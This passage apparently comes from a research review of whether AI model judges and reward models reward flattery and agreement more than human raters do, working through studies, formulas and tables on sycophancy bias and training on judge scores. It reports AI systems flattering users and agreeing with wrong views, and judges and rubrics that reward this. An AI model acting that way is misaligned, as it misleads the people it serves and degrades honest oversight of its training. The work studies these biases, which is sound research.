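*EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, found closer agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash and crowdworkers rated 100 dialogues written by models, and their scores correlated moderately to strongly for most of the models. The exception was GPT. Gemini gave its dialogues almost perfect marks on all seven criteria, including 5 out of 5 for general empathy, and marks that uniformly high can't help anyone choose between two good replies. The crowdworkers gave the same dialogues lower marks.

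*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) comes closest of these studies to a preference comparison. A model scored 150 conversations on six components of empathic communication and also ranked them by comparing pairs. People then chose between pairs of the same conversations. The ranking based on their choices correlated at 0.75 with the model's scores and 0.85 with its ranking. Single choices were much harder to predict. Each extra point of difference in the model's scores raised the odds of a person choosing the higher-scoring conversation by only about 16%.

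High correlations don't rule out that a model judge gives warmth less weight than people do. The model assessed only empathy, so it could rank the conversations in the same order as people and still give empathy little weight in a decision that also involved accuracy.

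## The view that model judges reward flattery more than people do

A model judge can give little credit for a cheerful tone and still favour a reply that takes the user's side. Suppose the umbrella seller asks, "Isn't it obvious that shoppers prefer a specialist?" One reply says she understands something most retailers miss. The other says that some shoppers look for specialists, but many buy an umbrella wherever they are when it rains. On this view, people would choose each reply about equally often, while a model judge would usually choose the first. A developer who replaced people with such judges would reward flattery more heavily.

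The main evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five features that models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with or validating the user's opinions instead of replying neutrally. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, then showed the same pairs to people and models. Bridge, the method that found gaps in how judges value warmth, uses existing responses instead.

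### Rewriting a response twice

It is hard to change only one feature of a response. If a language model rewrites an answer to make it more agreeable, it may also correct typos and tidy the layout, and the new version may win because it is tidier. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting the response a second time. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy in four steps:

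1. GPT-4o answers the user's question as helpfully as it can.
2. It rewrites the answer to agree more with the user, for instance by validating their perspective and mirroring their language.
3. It rewrites the result to take the agreeable language out again.
4. Raters compare the versions from steps 2 and 3, and never see the original.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for agreement and 0.5 for a tidy layout. The first rewrite adds both, so it scores 0.7 more than the original, and agreement seems to be worth more than three times its real value. The second rewrite removes only the agreement, so it scores 0.2 less than the first, which is the real value of agreement.

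Reber and colleagues observed these side effects when they had a model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. A reward model's scores for the twice-rewritten responses had a different distribution from its scores for the originals, although the sentiment was the same.

The method works only if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the cue, and if their value doesn't depend on whether the cue is present. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, but changes in length may not, since validating someone's opinion usually takes extra words. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the two versions about equally long for vagueness but gave no such instruction for sycophancy, so part of any preference for the agreeable version could be a preference for the longer one.

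The third step also produces an unusually plain answer, because GPT-4o removes any validation it finds. The test therefore compares a reply that is more agreeable than GPT-4o's normal answer with one that is probably less agreeable, which is a bigger difference than there would usually be between two ordinary replies.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair, let m be 1 if the model prefers the version with the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Let h be the same for the majority of the human raters. Over N pairs,

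skew = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

miscalibration = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N

Replacing m with h in the first formula gives the human skew. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the human majority. Here are two invented judges and five pairs.

| Pair | People prefer | Judge A prefers | Judge B prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flattering | flattering | plain |
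| 2 | flattering | flattering | flattering |
| 3 | plain | flattering | flattering |
| 4 | plain | flattering | plain |
| 5 | plain | plain | plain |
| Skew | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Miscalibration | | 40% | 40% |

Judge A and Judge B are equally miscalibrated, since each disagrees with people on two pairs out of five. Both of Judge A's disagreements favour flattery, while Judge B's cancel out, so only Judge A would push an assistant towards flattery.

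The miscalibration rate also needs a baseline. If people choose the flattering version in half the pairs, a judge whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them about 50% of the time, no matter how often it chooses the flattering version. A miscalibration rate of 40% is then only slightly better than guessing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human skew as the target for a model, which is reasonable when the aim is to predict human votes. But if people reward undeserved flattery, a judge that matches them perfectly will reward it too.

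### One hundred opinions

For the sycophancy test, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged at most three pairs, and each pair received three votes. The model judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

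The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human majority. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points, but a gap of 25 to 35 points is too wide to be chance.

A reward model trained on the judges' verdicts on these pairs would learn a strong preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.4. The 59% win rate for more agreeable responses on Chatbot Arena corresponds to 0.36, about a quarter as much.

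The 50% result for human raters calls for caution, because the raters agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict. Their reported agreement rate was 74.1% on the 85 pairs with a clear winner, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, for a rate of 75%. The raters agreed more on list formatting (80.7%) and jargon (77.3%).

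Perhaps most people didn't care whether the reply agreed with the user, or perhaps about half liked it when the reply agreed and half disliked it. Both would produce an even split and a low rate of agreement. Either way, the human majority on any pair depended largely on which three people voted, which makes miscalibration hard to interpret. The skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs.

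The judges probably noticed the agreement in the agreeable replies they chose. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people and a language model rated flattery and agreement in the same conversations on nine-point scales. The model's ratings correlated with people's at least as well as people's correlated with each other. Like people, the model also rated conversations with a more sycophantic chatbot higher on both scales.

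A different kind of experiment also suggests that model judges reward what they could recognise as sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between responses under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices, with a separate weight for each of several rated qualities. The weight for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. This supports the claim that models reward sycophancy, but it doesn't show that they reward it more than people do, because the weight describes only Gemma's choices.

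It is unclear why model judges would reward flattery more than people do. One guess is that a judge may give higher scores to replies it would have written itself, since judges are usually assistants and assistants tend to agree with their users. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues can't test this, because they could examine the data behind their reward models but not the data behind the three judges, which are commercial products.

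### Reward models behaved differently

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of 80,000 preference comparisons. On the sycophancy pairs, the models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. The paper's broader finding that reward models exaggerate superficial features comes mainly from features other than sycophancy. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version in 60.1%, compared with 33.7%.

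The researchers then tried to remove the biases through further training. For sycophancy, they took training pairs in which neither response was sycophantic and had GPT-4o add agreement to the losing response. They trained the reward models on 500 of these altered pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. This should teach a model not to choose a worse response because it is agreeable.

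This training brought the reward models much closer to people on jargon and vagueness, but it slightly increased their disagreement with people on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers' explanation is that the models already underrated agreement compared with people, and the training pushed them further in that direction. The confidence interval for the change implies that the models' skew fell from about 47% to about 39%, while the human skew stayed at about 50%.

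Neither change is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of 11.0 points to a rise of 18.7, and the interval for the change in skew also includes zero. The explanation makes sense, but the same numbers could arise if retraining had no effect on sycophancy. The design may also have weakened the training signal, because GPT-4o added the agreement to responses that had already lost, so a reward model could often pick the winner on quality without learning anything about agreement.

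Other researchers have also had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. It reports how often a model that would otherwise have preferred the right answer prefers the user's answer instead. The researchers then tried to remove the bias by deleting an internal pattern that distinguishes agreement from disagreement. The table shows the rate before and after the deletion.

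| Reward model | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% → 78.5% | 55.3% → 56.9% |
| AllenAI, based on Llama 8B | 75.6% → 88.7% | 50.0% → 36.2% |
| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 23.9% → 22.3% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 21.9% → 19.4% |

The same treatment made the AllenAI model better at resisting wrong answers about general knowledge and worse at resisting them in mathematics. Before treatment, the most easily swayed model sided with the user on mathematics more than three times as often as the least easily swayed one. A finding about reward models in general may therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), when several features correlate with quality, correcting a reward model for one of them can also redirect training towards the others.

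Shapira and colleagues compared average scores, which depend less on individual responses. For each prompt in which a user leaned towards a wrong answer, they sampled 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The models favoured correction on most prompts, but an assistant trained with them could still learn to agree on the others.

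These results suggest that the view holds for model judges but not for reward models in general. Sharma and colleagues had found that Claude 2's reward model sometimes chose sycophantic answers over true ones, but their test used false beliefs, not opinions like the one about modern art.

### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

A second comparison of people and a model comes from MultiPref, the dataset in which GPT-4-Turbo favoured formal language more than people did. Findeis and colleagues measured how closely each trait was associated with winning in 10,000 of its conversations, using two sets of expert votes and two sets of non-expert votes.

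| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.30, +0.32 | +0.37, +0.37 | +0.38 |
| More structured formatting | +0.22, +0.23 | +0.25, +0.26 | +0.29 |
| More formal language | +0.10, +0.11 | +0.12, +0.13 | +0.17 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured the same traits, the experts least strongly and the model most strongly. For verbosity, the gap between experts and non-experts was larger than the gap between non-experts and the model. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts.

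The model may also just be more consistent than people, whose votes vary with their mood, attention and knowledge of the subject. Skew can't rule this out either, because it measures how often the flattering version wins, not by how much. A judge with a small but steady preference for agreement could choose the agreeable version in 80% of pairs, while people with the same average preference stayed much closer to 50%.

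Which explanation is right matters to developers because a more consistent judge also rewards accuracy more consistently, so an assistant trained on its verdicts would not necessarily become more flattering. It would if the judge gave flattery more weight relative to accuracy than people do, but neither study measures this relative weight.

The largest differences in MultiPref are in length, formatting and formality, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery. For compliments, enthusiasm and agreement, Findeis and colleagues report results for all the human raters together. Their measure can be split into two figures, the share of pairs in which one reply has more of a trait and how often people chose that reply. The second figure is calculated here from their published agreement scores.

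| The reply… | MultiPref: share of pairs | MultiPref: how often it won | Chatbot Arena: share of pairs | Chatbot Arena: how often it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compliments the user's question more | 14% | 74% | 17% | 57% |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 19% | 73% | 18% | 59% |
| agrees more with the user | 4% | 52% | 11% | 66% |
| agrees even when the user is wrong | 2% | 32% | 5% | 65% |

MultiPref's human raters chose the more complimentary reply about 74% of the time, close to the model judges' preference for sycophancy in the other experiment. This is compatible with the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because the other features of MultiPref's replies weren't held constant, and the complimentary ones may also have been longer or more thorough. Still, it shows that people can heavily favour flattering replies when the flattery comes with other things they like.

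Agreement followed a different pattern. MultiPref's raters, who judged replies to other people's prompts, usually rejected replies that agreed with a user who was wrong, but Chatbot Arena's voters, who had written the prompts themselves, usually chose such replies.

The researchers' comparison of rater types shows only the widest gaps, so GPT-4-Turbo's preference for compliments in MultiPref can have differed from people's by at most about 0.06 on their scale. Even a gap that small could matter, because the scale covers all the pairs and compliments distinguished the replies in only 14% of them. A gap of 0.06 would be enough for GPT-4-Turbo to choose the more complimentary reply in more than 90% of those pairs. MultiPref is therefore compatible with the view that model judges reward flattery more than people do, but also with no difference.

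### Objections to the comparison

The direct evidence for this view is limited to three judges and 100 questions. One objection is that the sycophancy was too obvious. The example Bharadwaj and colleagues give is a reply to a question about the benefits of exercise, which says it is "truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". A person who reads that next to a plain answer may well find it ridiculous. If all the pairs were like this, the experiment would mainly show that people notice and dislike blatant sycophancy.

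The test pairs were probably subtler than the illustration, because the instruction to GPT-4o asked for agreement and validation but warned against overdoing them. The illustration's question about exercise also contains no opinion to agree with, unlike the questions in the test. The illustration is therefore mostly flattery, while the experiment mostly measures agreement, so the experiment's result may not apply to compliments.

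The human raters were also third parties, reading replies to someone else's opinion about modern art, and some may have held the opposite opinion. The model judges were third parties too, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But people rating replies to their own messages seem to reward agreement more, and they are the raters a model judge would replace on a site like Chatbot Arena. If their skew were 59%, the gap between humans and model judges would shrink from 25–35 points to 16–26.

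People and models also worked under somewhat different conditions. The researchers required people to justify their choices in detail and warned that they would reject careless submissions. The model judges gave a verdict first and then a brief justification. Having to defend their choices may have made people less willing to vote for a reply just because it was pleasant. Both people and models could call a tie, and the size of the gap between them depends on how ties are counted.

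Finally, the judges are old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, published in March 2026, covers 12 biases, including sycophancy, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. But that doesn't show whether people are less susceptible. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues using judges from 2026. After withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI, for one, promised to test for sycophancy before releases, so newer models may be less sycophantic. But a model that has learned not to flatter its own users won't necessarily mark down a reply that flatters someone else.

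## Why the direct comparisons disagree

Two studies that had people and model judges rate the same responses found opposite results. Maia Polo and colleagues found that judges gave positive words and lively writing less credit than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges chose the reply that agreed with the user in about 80% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The studies differ in almost every part of their design, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

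| | Warmth study (Maia Polo) | Flattery study (Bharadwaj) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Positive words, tone, creativity or engagement | Agreement with an opinion the user has expressed |
| Responses | Existing answers | One answer, rewritten to add agreement and again to remove it |
| Human raters | Chatbot Arena visitors, and annotators scoring answers against a rubric | Paid participants reading replies to someone else |
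| Model judges | Six, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

### Chance and inconsistency

The flattery study had only 100 pairs, so luck is worth ruling out. If judges choose the flattering reply in 80 pairs and people choose it in 50, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval for the true gap is roughly 17 to 43 points, or 1.96 standard errors (about 12.5 points) either side of the estimate. This formula treats the two sets of pairs as separate, but people and judges saw the same pairs. Even if they disagreed as often as those totals allow, the interval would widen only to about 15 to 45 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

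Inconsistent rating is harder to rule out because it would push each study towards its reported result. Random mistakes by the judges could create gaps like those in the warmth study, and careless votes by people would pull their preference in the flattery study towards 50%.

A rough calculation suggests that this is not enough. An 80% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.4. If people had the same average preference but their votes were twice as noisy, the effective advantage would halve, and a single vote would go to the agreeing reply 67% of the time. With four times the noise, the figure would be 59%. Taking the majority of three votes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, cancels some of the noise and raises these figures to 74% and 63%.

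People would have to vote almost at random to reach 50%, and they may have, since the three votes on each pair matched about as often as coin tosses would. But if whether a response agrees with the user had almost no effect on their votes, they can't care about it much, so they would still differ from the judges.

### Warmth and agreement are different cues

A judge can undervalue warmth and overvalue agreement at the same time. The warmth study could not have detected overvalued agreement, because Maia Polo and colleagues measured every feature from the response alone. GPT-4o-mini rated the tone of each response without the user's message, so its ratings could not show whether the response agreed with the user.

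Suppose the umbrella seller writes that her plan is hopeless, and the reply is "You're right, it won't work." The reply agrees with her completely but would score low for positive emotion. If she writes that the plan can't fail, a cheerful reply about finding a cheaper lease contradicts her but would score high. Compliments fall somewhere between agreement and positive emotion, since "a rare instinct for business" would probably raise the positive emotion score.

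People also react differently to these cues. The Social Sycophancy Scale, which Rehani and colleagues published in March 2026, has eight statements about a chatbot, including "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" (excitement), "Showed excessive flattery" (obsequiousness) and "Supported A's viewpoint" (uncritical agreement), where A is the user. The table shows how each impression correlated with two other ratings in two groups of readers.

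| Impression of the chatbot | Intention to use it | Quality of its information |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | +0.29, +0.32 | +0.26, +0.26 |
| Uncritical agreement | +0.01, +0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |

Readers liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and were indifferent to agreement. These preferences fit both studies well. People in the warmth study gave more credit for engaging writing than the judges did, and people in the flattery study split evenly over agreement. A judge that rewarded excitement and agreement about equally would seem to underrate excitement and overrate agreement compared with people.

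The fit is only suggestive, because the readers rated one conversation instead of choosing between two replies. The difference between cues also can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies' results differ on length too, and length is the same cue in both.

### Natural pairs and rewritten pairs

All six model judges in the warmth study gave longer answers less credit than people did, whereas the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured the longer version of an answer more than people did.

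The way the researchers obtained the pairs may explain this. When two models answer a question independently, the longer answer often includes something the shorter one lacks, such as an example or a step. To create the rewritten pairs, GPT-4o had to make an answer longer without changing anything else, so the extra words were probably padding. People may value extra content more than model judges do, and also dislike padding more.

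Warmth could work in the same way, since people who prefer a lively answer on Chatbot Arena may be voting for its substance. In a rewritten pair, both replies have much the same substance, so any preference has to come from the agreement itself.

Raters' preference for jargon can depend heavily on the type of pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. This difference of more than 30 points is about as large as the gap between people and judges on agreement. The researchers suggest that raters notice a feature more easily when it is isolated.

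The same comparison counts against this explanation for agreement, though, because the correlation between sycophancy and people's votes was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. The correlation for length was also about the same in both, which casts some doubt on the idea about padding. But the training data isn't an ideal stand-in for ordinary votes, because part of it comes from a dataset built to counteract biases in model judges.

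### How much validation a reply contains

The amount of agreement may matter as much as the kind. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life and rate a chatbot's replies. The replies came in five levels:

- critical: questions the user's perspective
- neutral: neither supports nor opposes it
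- affirmative: polite and mildly warm, with limited support
- sycophantic: praises the user and takes their side
- hyper-sycophantic: glorifies the user's perspective

Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell at the two sycophantic levels. Perceived warmth also peaked at the affirmative level, except for personal relationships, where it rose again for the most sycophantic replies.

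If votes follow the same curve, the result of a comparison depends on where the two replies lie on it. People would prefer an affirmative reply to both a critical one and a hyper-sycophantic one, so validation would appear to help in the first comparison and hurt in the second. If the two replies lie on opposite sides of the peak, people might split evenly even though they care about validation. This could have happened in the flattery study, where GPT-4o added agreement to one version and removed it from the other.

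*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found a similar limit among people using a chatbot themselves. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and discussed most of them with a chatbot. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

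Model judges might prefer a higher level of validation than people do, or they might always prefer more. We can't tell which from Yu and Rau's study, because the models rated only how sycophantic the replies were, not how much they trusted them.

### Ties

A person who sees no real difference between two replies can call a tie. If a judge has to pick a winner, the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Suppose people vote on 100 pairs, with these invented results:

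| Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flattering reply is better | 45 |
| Plain reply is better | 35 |
| Tie | 20 |

The same votes give different gaps between people and a judge depending on how ties are counted. People pick the flattering reply in 45% of all pairs, or 56% (45 out of 80) of those with a winner. If a judge picks it 80% of the time and never calls a tie, the gap is 35 points by the first count and 24 by the second. Counting each tie as half a win for both replies puts people at 55% and the gap at 25 points.

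The judges in both studies could call a tie when they compared pairs. Ties could still have affected the flattery study if people called them more often, but the published figures limit how much. People reached a clear verdict on 85 of the 100 sycophancy pairs, and the rest were ties or fully split votes. If people preferred the agreeing reply in 50 pairs, leaving out the 15 without a clear verdict would raise their figure from 50% to 59% (50 of 85). A judge at 80% would still be 21 points ahead, and leaving out any ties it called would widen the gap by raising its figure.

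Ties could therefore explain at most about nine points of the 30-point gap. If the 50% figure already excludes the unclear pairs, ties explain none of it.

### Raters with no pride at stake

The people in the flattery study read replies to someone else's opinions. Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to notice flattery when it is directed at them. Someone who thinks their own opinion is sensible may take a sycophantic reply as reasonable agreement, while an outsider recognizes the flattery. If so, the gap between judges and real users would be smaller.

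Pride could also make people value warmth more than a model does when a reply is addressed to them, but it probably does not explain the gap in positive words. That gap appeared on BigGen Bench, whose annotators had no pride at stake, and was not among the significant gaps on Chatbot Arena.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* showed that people do not always want more agreement when they are the ones receiving it. Pride may explain some of the gap in the flattery study, but it does not explain the warmth results well.

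### Different judges

The two studies had no judge models in common, and the models' size may explain the conflict better than their age, since both sets date from 2025 or earlier. At least four of the six judges in the warmth study were small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, while the flattery study used larger ones. GPT-4.1, the largest general model in the warmth study, also showed the smallest gaps for positive words and for creativity or engagement. If larger judges value warmth about as much as people do, only the flattery result would apply to them.

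The evidence that the result depends on the choice of judge is weak, because the judges' weights are on different scales. All six judges also differed from people in the same direction on both measures, which would be odd if the choice mattered.

The flattery result doesn't seem to depend on a single judge either. If one of the three had been neutral, at 50%, the other two would have had to average 95% to produce the overall 80%.

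A single experiment could separate several of these explanations, but neither study ran it. Researchers could write four replies to each message, one for each combination of warm or cool tone and agreement or disagreement with the user. The same people and the same model judges would compare the replies, with some of the people rating replies to their own messages. If model judges were swayed less than people by warmth but more by agreement, both differences would appear in the same data.

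### Whether judges notice flattery

Judges might also favour agreeing replies because they fail to notice the flattery. People can mark a reply down for flattery only if they notice it, and the same should be true of a model.

Several studies suggest that models do detect sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues gave three models 838 conversations with chatbots, some instructed to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. The table shows how much higher the sycophantic chatbots scored on the five-point scale.

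| Impression | People, in two studies | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76, 1.19 | 2.55, 2.45, 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65, 1.27 | 2.09, 2.45, 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42, 0.40 | 2.16, 2.21, 1.85 |

The models rated the sycophantic chatbots and the others further apart than people did on every measure. In the last row, people rated the sycophantic chatbots only slightly more excited than the others, while the models rated them much more excited. The models may have applied one general impression of sycophancy to all eight statements. People seem to reward excitement and penalise obsequiousness, which a judge that blends the two would struggle to do. The comparison is imperfect because people read only a small selection of the conversations, and each model rated each conversation only once.

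*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared ratings of 160 conversations by four research assistants and Claude Sonnet 4, with two assistants reading each conversation. The raters marked which arguments from a list the chatbot had raised. For the decision about giving money to a stranger, the list included wanting to be generous and the risk that the money would get lost. The assistants agreed with the model 79.0% of the time and with each other 72.9% of the time. These figures measure agreement on which arguments the chatbot raised, not on whether it was flattering.

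This is still relevant to sycophancy, because a chatbot can agree with someone by mentioning only the arguments on their side. The rates are less impressive than they look, because the assistants marked an argument as present about 31% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on 57% of the items. The researchers calculate that they would get these results if the model were right about 93% of the time and each assistant about 84%.

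The raters also scored flattery and agreement directly, on scales from 1 to 9 with 5 as the midpoint.

| | Flattery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model and a person | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between two people | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Average score for the ordinary chatbot, from people | 5.41 | 5.80 |
| Average score for the ordinary chatbot, from the model | 6.29 | 7.47 |
| Rise for the more sycophantic chatbot, from people | 0.69 | 1.16 |
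| Rise for the more sycophantic chatbot, from the model | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The model's flattery ratings matched people's ratings better than people's matched each other. Its agreement ratings did worse, though the difference could be chance. People rated the ordinary chatbot close to neutral on flattery, while the model rated it as clearly flattering. When the chatbot was made more sycophantic, the model's agreement ratings rose less than people's did, perhaps because the model's were already near the top of the scale.

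Newer models can also distinguish degrees of sycophancy. Yu and Rau gave the replies from their five levels of sycophancy to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Doubao Seed 1.8. Each model rated every reply 100 times, without being given examples or the reply's intended level. The models' scores rose with the level, as people's had, although models and people used the scale somewhat differently.

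*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) offers weaker support. A Gemini model scored thousands of responses from Gemini models for sycophancy, and it agreed with a consensus of human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. But that comparison covered only 73 responses, and the five raters included the author and three family members.

Keough's more useful result is that a simple verdict of "challenged" or "agreed" explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores. The judge's scores for how far each response refused the user's request determined the verdict. A response could refuse the request and still flatter the user, so the verdict could leave out flattery that the judge had recorded.

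Recognising flattery is therefore separate from rewarding it. A model's flattery rating should depend only on how flattering the reply is, but its choice of the better reply also depends on whether it treats flattery as a fault, a courtesy or irrelevant. A judge could give the reply that praises the umbrella seller's courage the highest possible score for flattery and still vote for it. None of these four studies also asked the models which reply they preferred, so they can't show how recognising flattery affects a judge's choice.

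### What researchers ask people

Researchers have also seldom asked people whether they notice sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how studies measure it. Some studies give the model a made-up user profile and check whether its answers change to suit that user. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, slip misleading words into a question or have another model label the responses. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive sycophancy, and the only one with human raters had them judge the model's overall performance.

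The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study, whom the review arguably overlooks, chose between true and sycophantic answers, but they too were judging which answer was better, not whether either was sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who haven't measured people's perceptions use a term such as "agreeableness bias" instead of "sycophancy".

Studies from 2026, including those by Rehani and colleagues and Yu and Rau, have begun to fill this gap. It still affects the flattery study, which counted a reply as sycophantic because GPT-4o had followed an instruction to make it more agreeable, whether or not people noticed. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected written explanations, and checking these for complaints about flattery would be an easy way to find out whether people did notice.

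## How instructions and knowledge of the user change a model's judgement

Whether a model judge treats flattery as a fault or a courtesy depends partly on its instructions. A developer who tells a judge to reward supportive answers probably wants replies that are kind to the umbrella seller, but the judge may give top marks to the reply that assures her the plan will work. Information about the user may also affect a model's judgement, such as her opinions, her mood or the fact that she is the one asking. Most research on the effect of such information tests models that answer people, and models may behave differently when judging other models' answers.

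### How "supportiveness" became a reward for agreement

Besides analysing human votes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of a judge that had instructions to prize a particular value. They deliberately chose values that were likely to cause trouble:

1. They started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI systems had shown in real conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet rated each from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to make an assistant sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. "Helpfulness" scored 4 and "analytical rigor" scored 1.
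2. They kept 200 values that combined a high rating with frequent use. For each one, Claude read 20 user messages, each with a sycophantic reply and a more appropriate one, and predicted which reply a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer.
3. From the 50 values most closely tied to sycophantic choices, they picked 20 with different meanings, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and supportiveness.

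For all 200 values, Claude predicted that the judge would choose the sycophantic reply more than half the time, with rates from 55% for "safety" to 90% for "empathy". These rates are probably too high, because the prompt explained how each value might lead to sycophancy before asking for the prediction, and because the judge was imaginary.

Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each of the 20 values. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but many rubrics rewarded it. Under the supportiveness rubric, the best responses "validate their views", and the judge should penalise responses that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The ordinary meaning of "supportive" doesn't require any of this. A supportive friend could tell the umbrella seller that her sales won't cover the rent and help her look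 for a cheaper shop, but would lose marks under the supportiveness rubric.

Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite. For supportiveness, this meant honest criticism and appropriate doubt.

### Training on the judge's scores

The researchers used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters. For each prompt, it wrote eight responses. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored each from 1 to 5 using one rubric, and the researchers rescaled the scores to rewards between 0 and 1. The training method then compares each reward r with the others in its group:

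A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the average of the eight rewards, σ is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose two of eight replies to the umbrella seller flatter her and score 5, while the other six score 3. The rewards are 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The flattering replies get an A of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the flattering replies had scored only 4, the A values would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. When nothing else separates the replies, a judge's slight preference for flattery therefore affects training as much as a strong one.

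The researchers tested the trained models on about 3,300 messages written to tempt an assistant into undeserved agreement. The grader for this test did not see the rubrics. The table shows how much more often models trained to satisfy a value agreed inappropriately than models trained on its opposite.

| Training steps | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
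| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end of training, the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%, and the gap was still growing. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from rewarding the values and one-third from rewarding their opposites.

All 20 values produced a gap in the same direction, which would be very unlikely by chance. The largest gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The gap for "user compliance" was only 3.73 points, although under its rubric the judge had to penalise any reply that corrected the user. The gap for a single value could easily be off by two points, so the exact order of the values is unreliable.

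A three-point gap is modest given how openly some of the rubrics called for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only one small model and one training method, and they note that the effect may be weaker with larger models or other methods.

Only the judge's instructions differed between the training runs, so this experiment tests how instructions affect judging. But it measured the effect in the trained assistant's answers. No people scored responses with the same rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether a person given the same instructions would have rewarded agreement any less.

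### Values picked at random

The researchers repeated the training with 20 randomly drawn values and got mixed results. Emphasising "self-expression" or "context-awareness" increased inappropriate agreement compared with the opposite rubric, while emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" reduced it.

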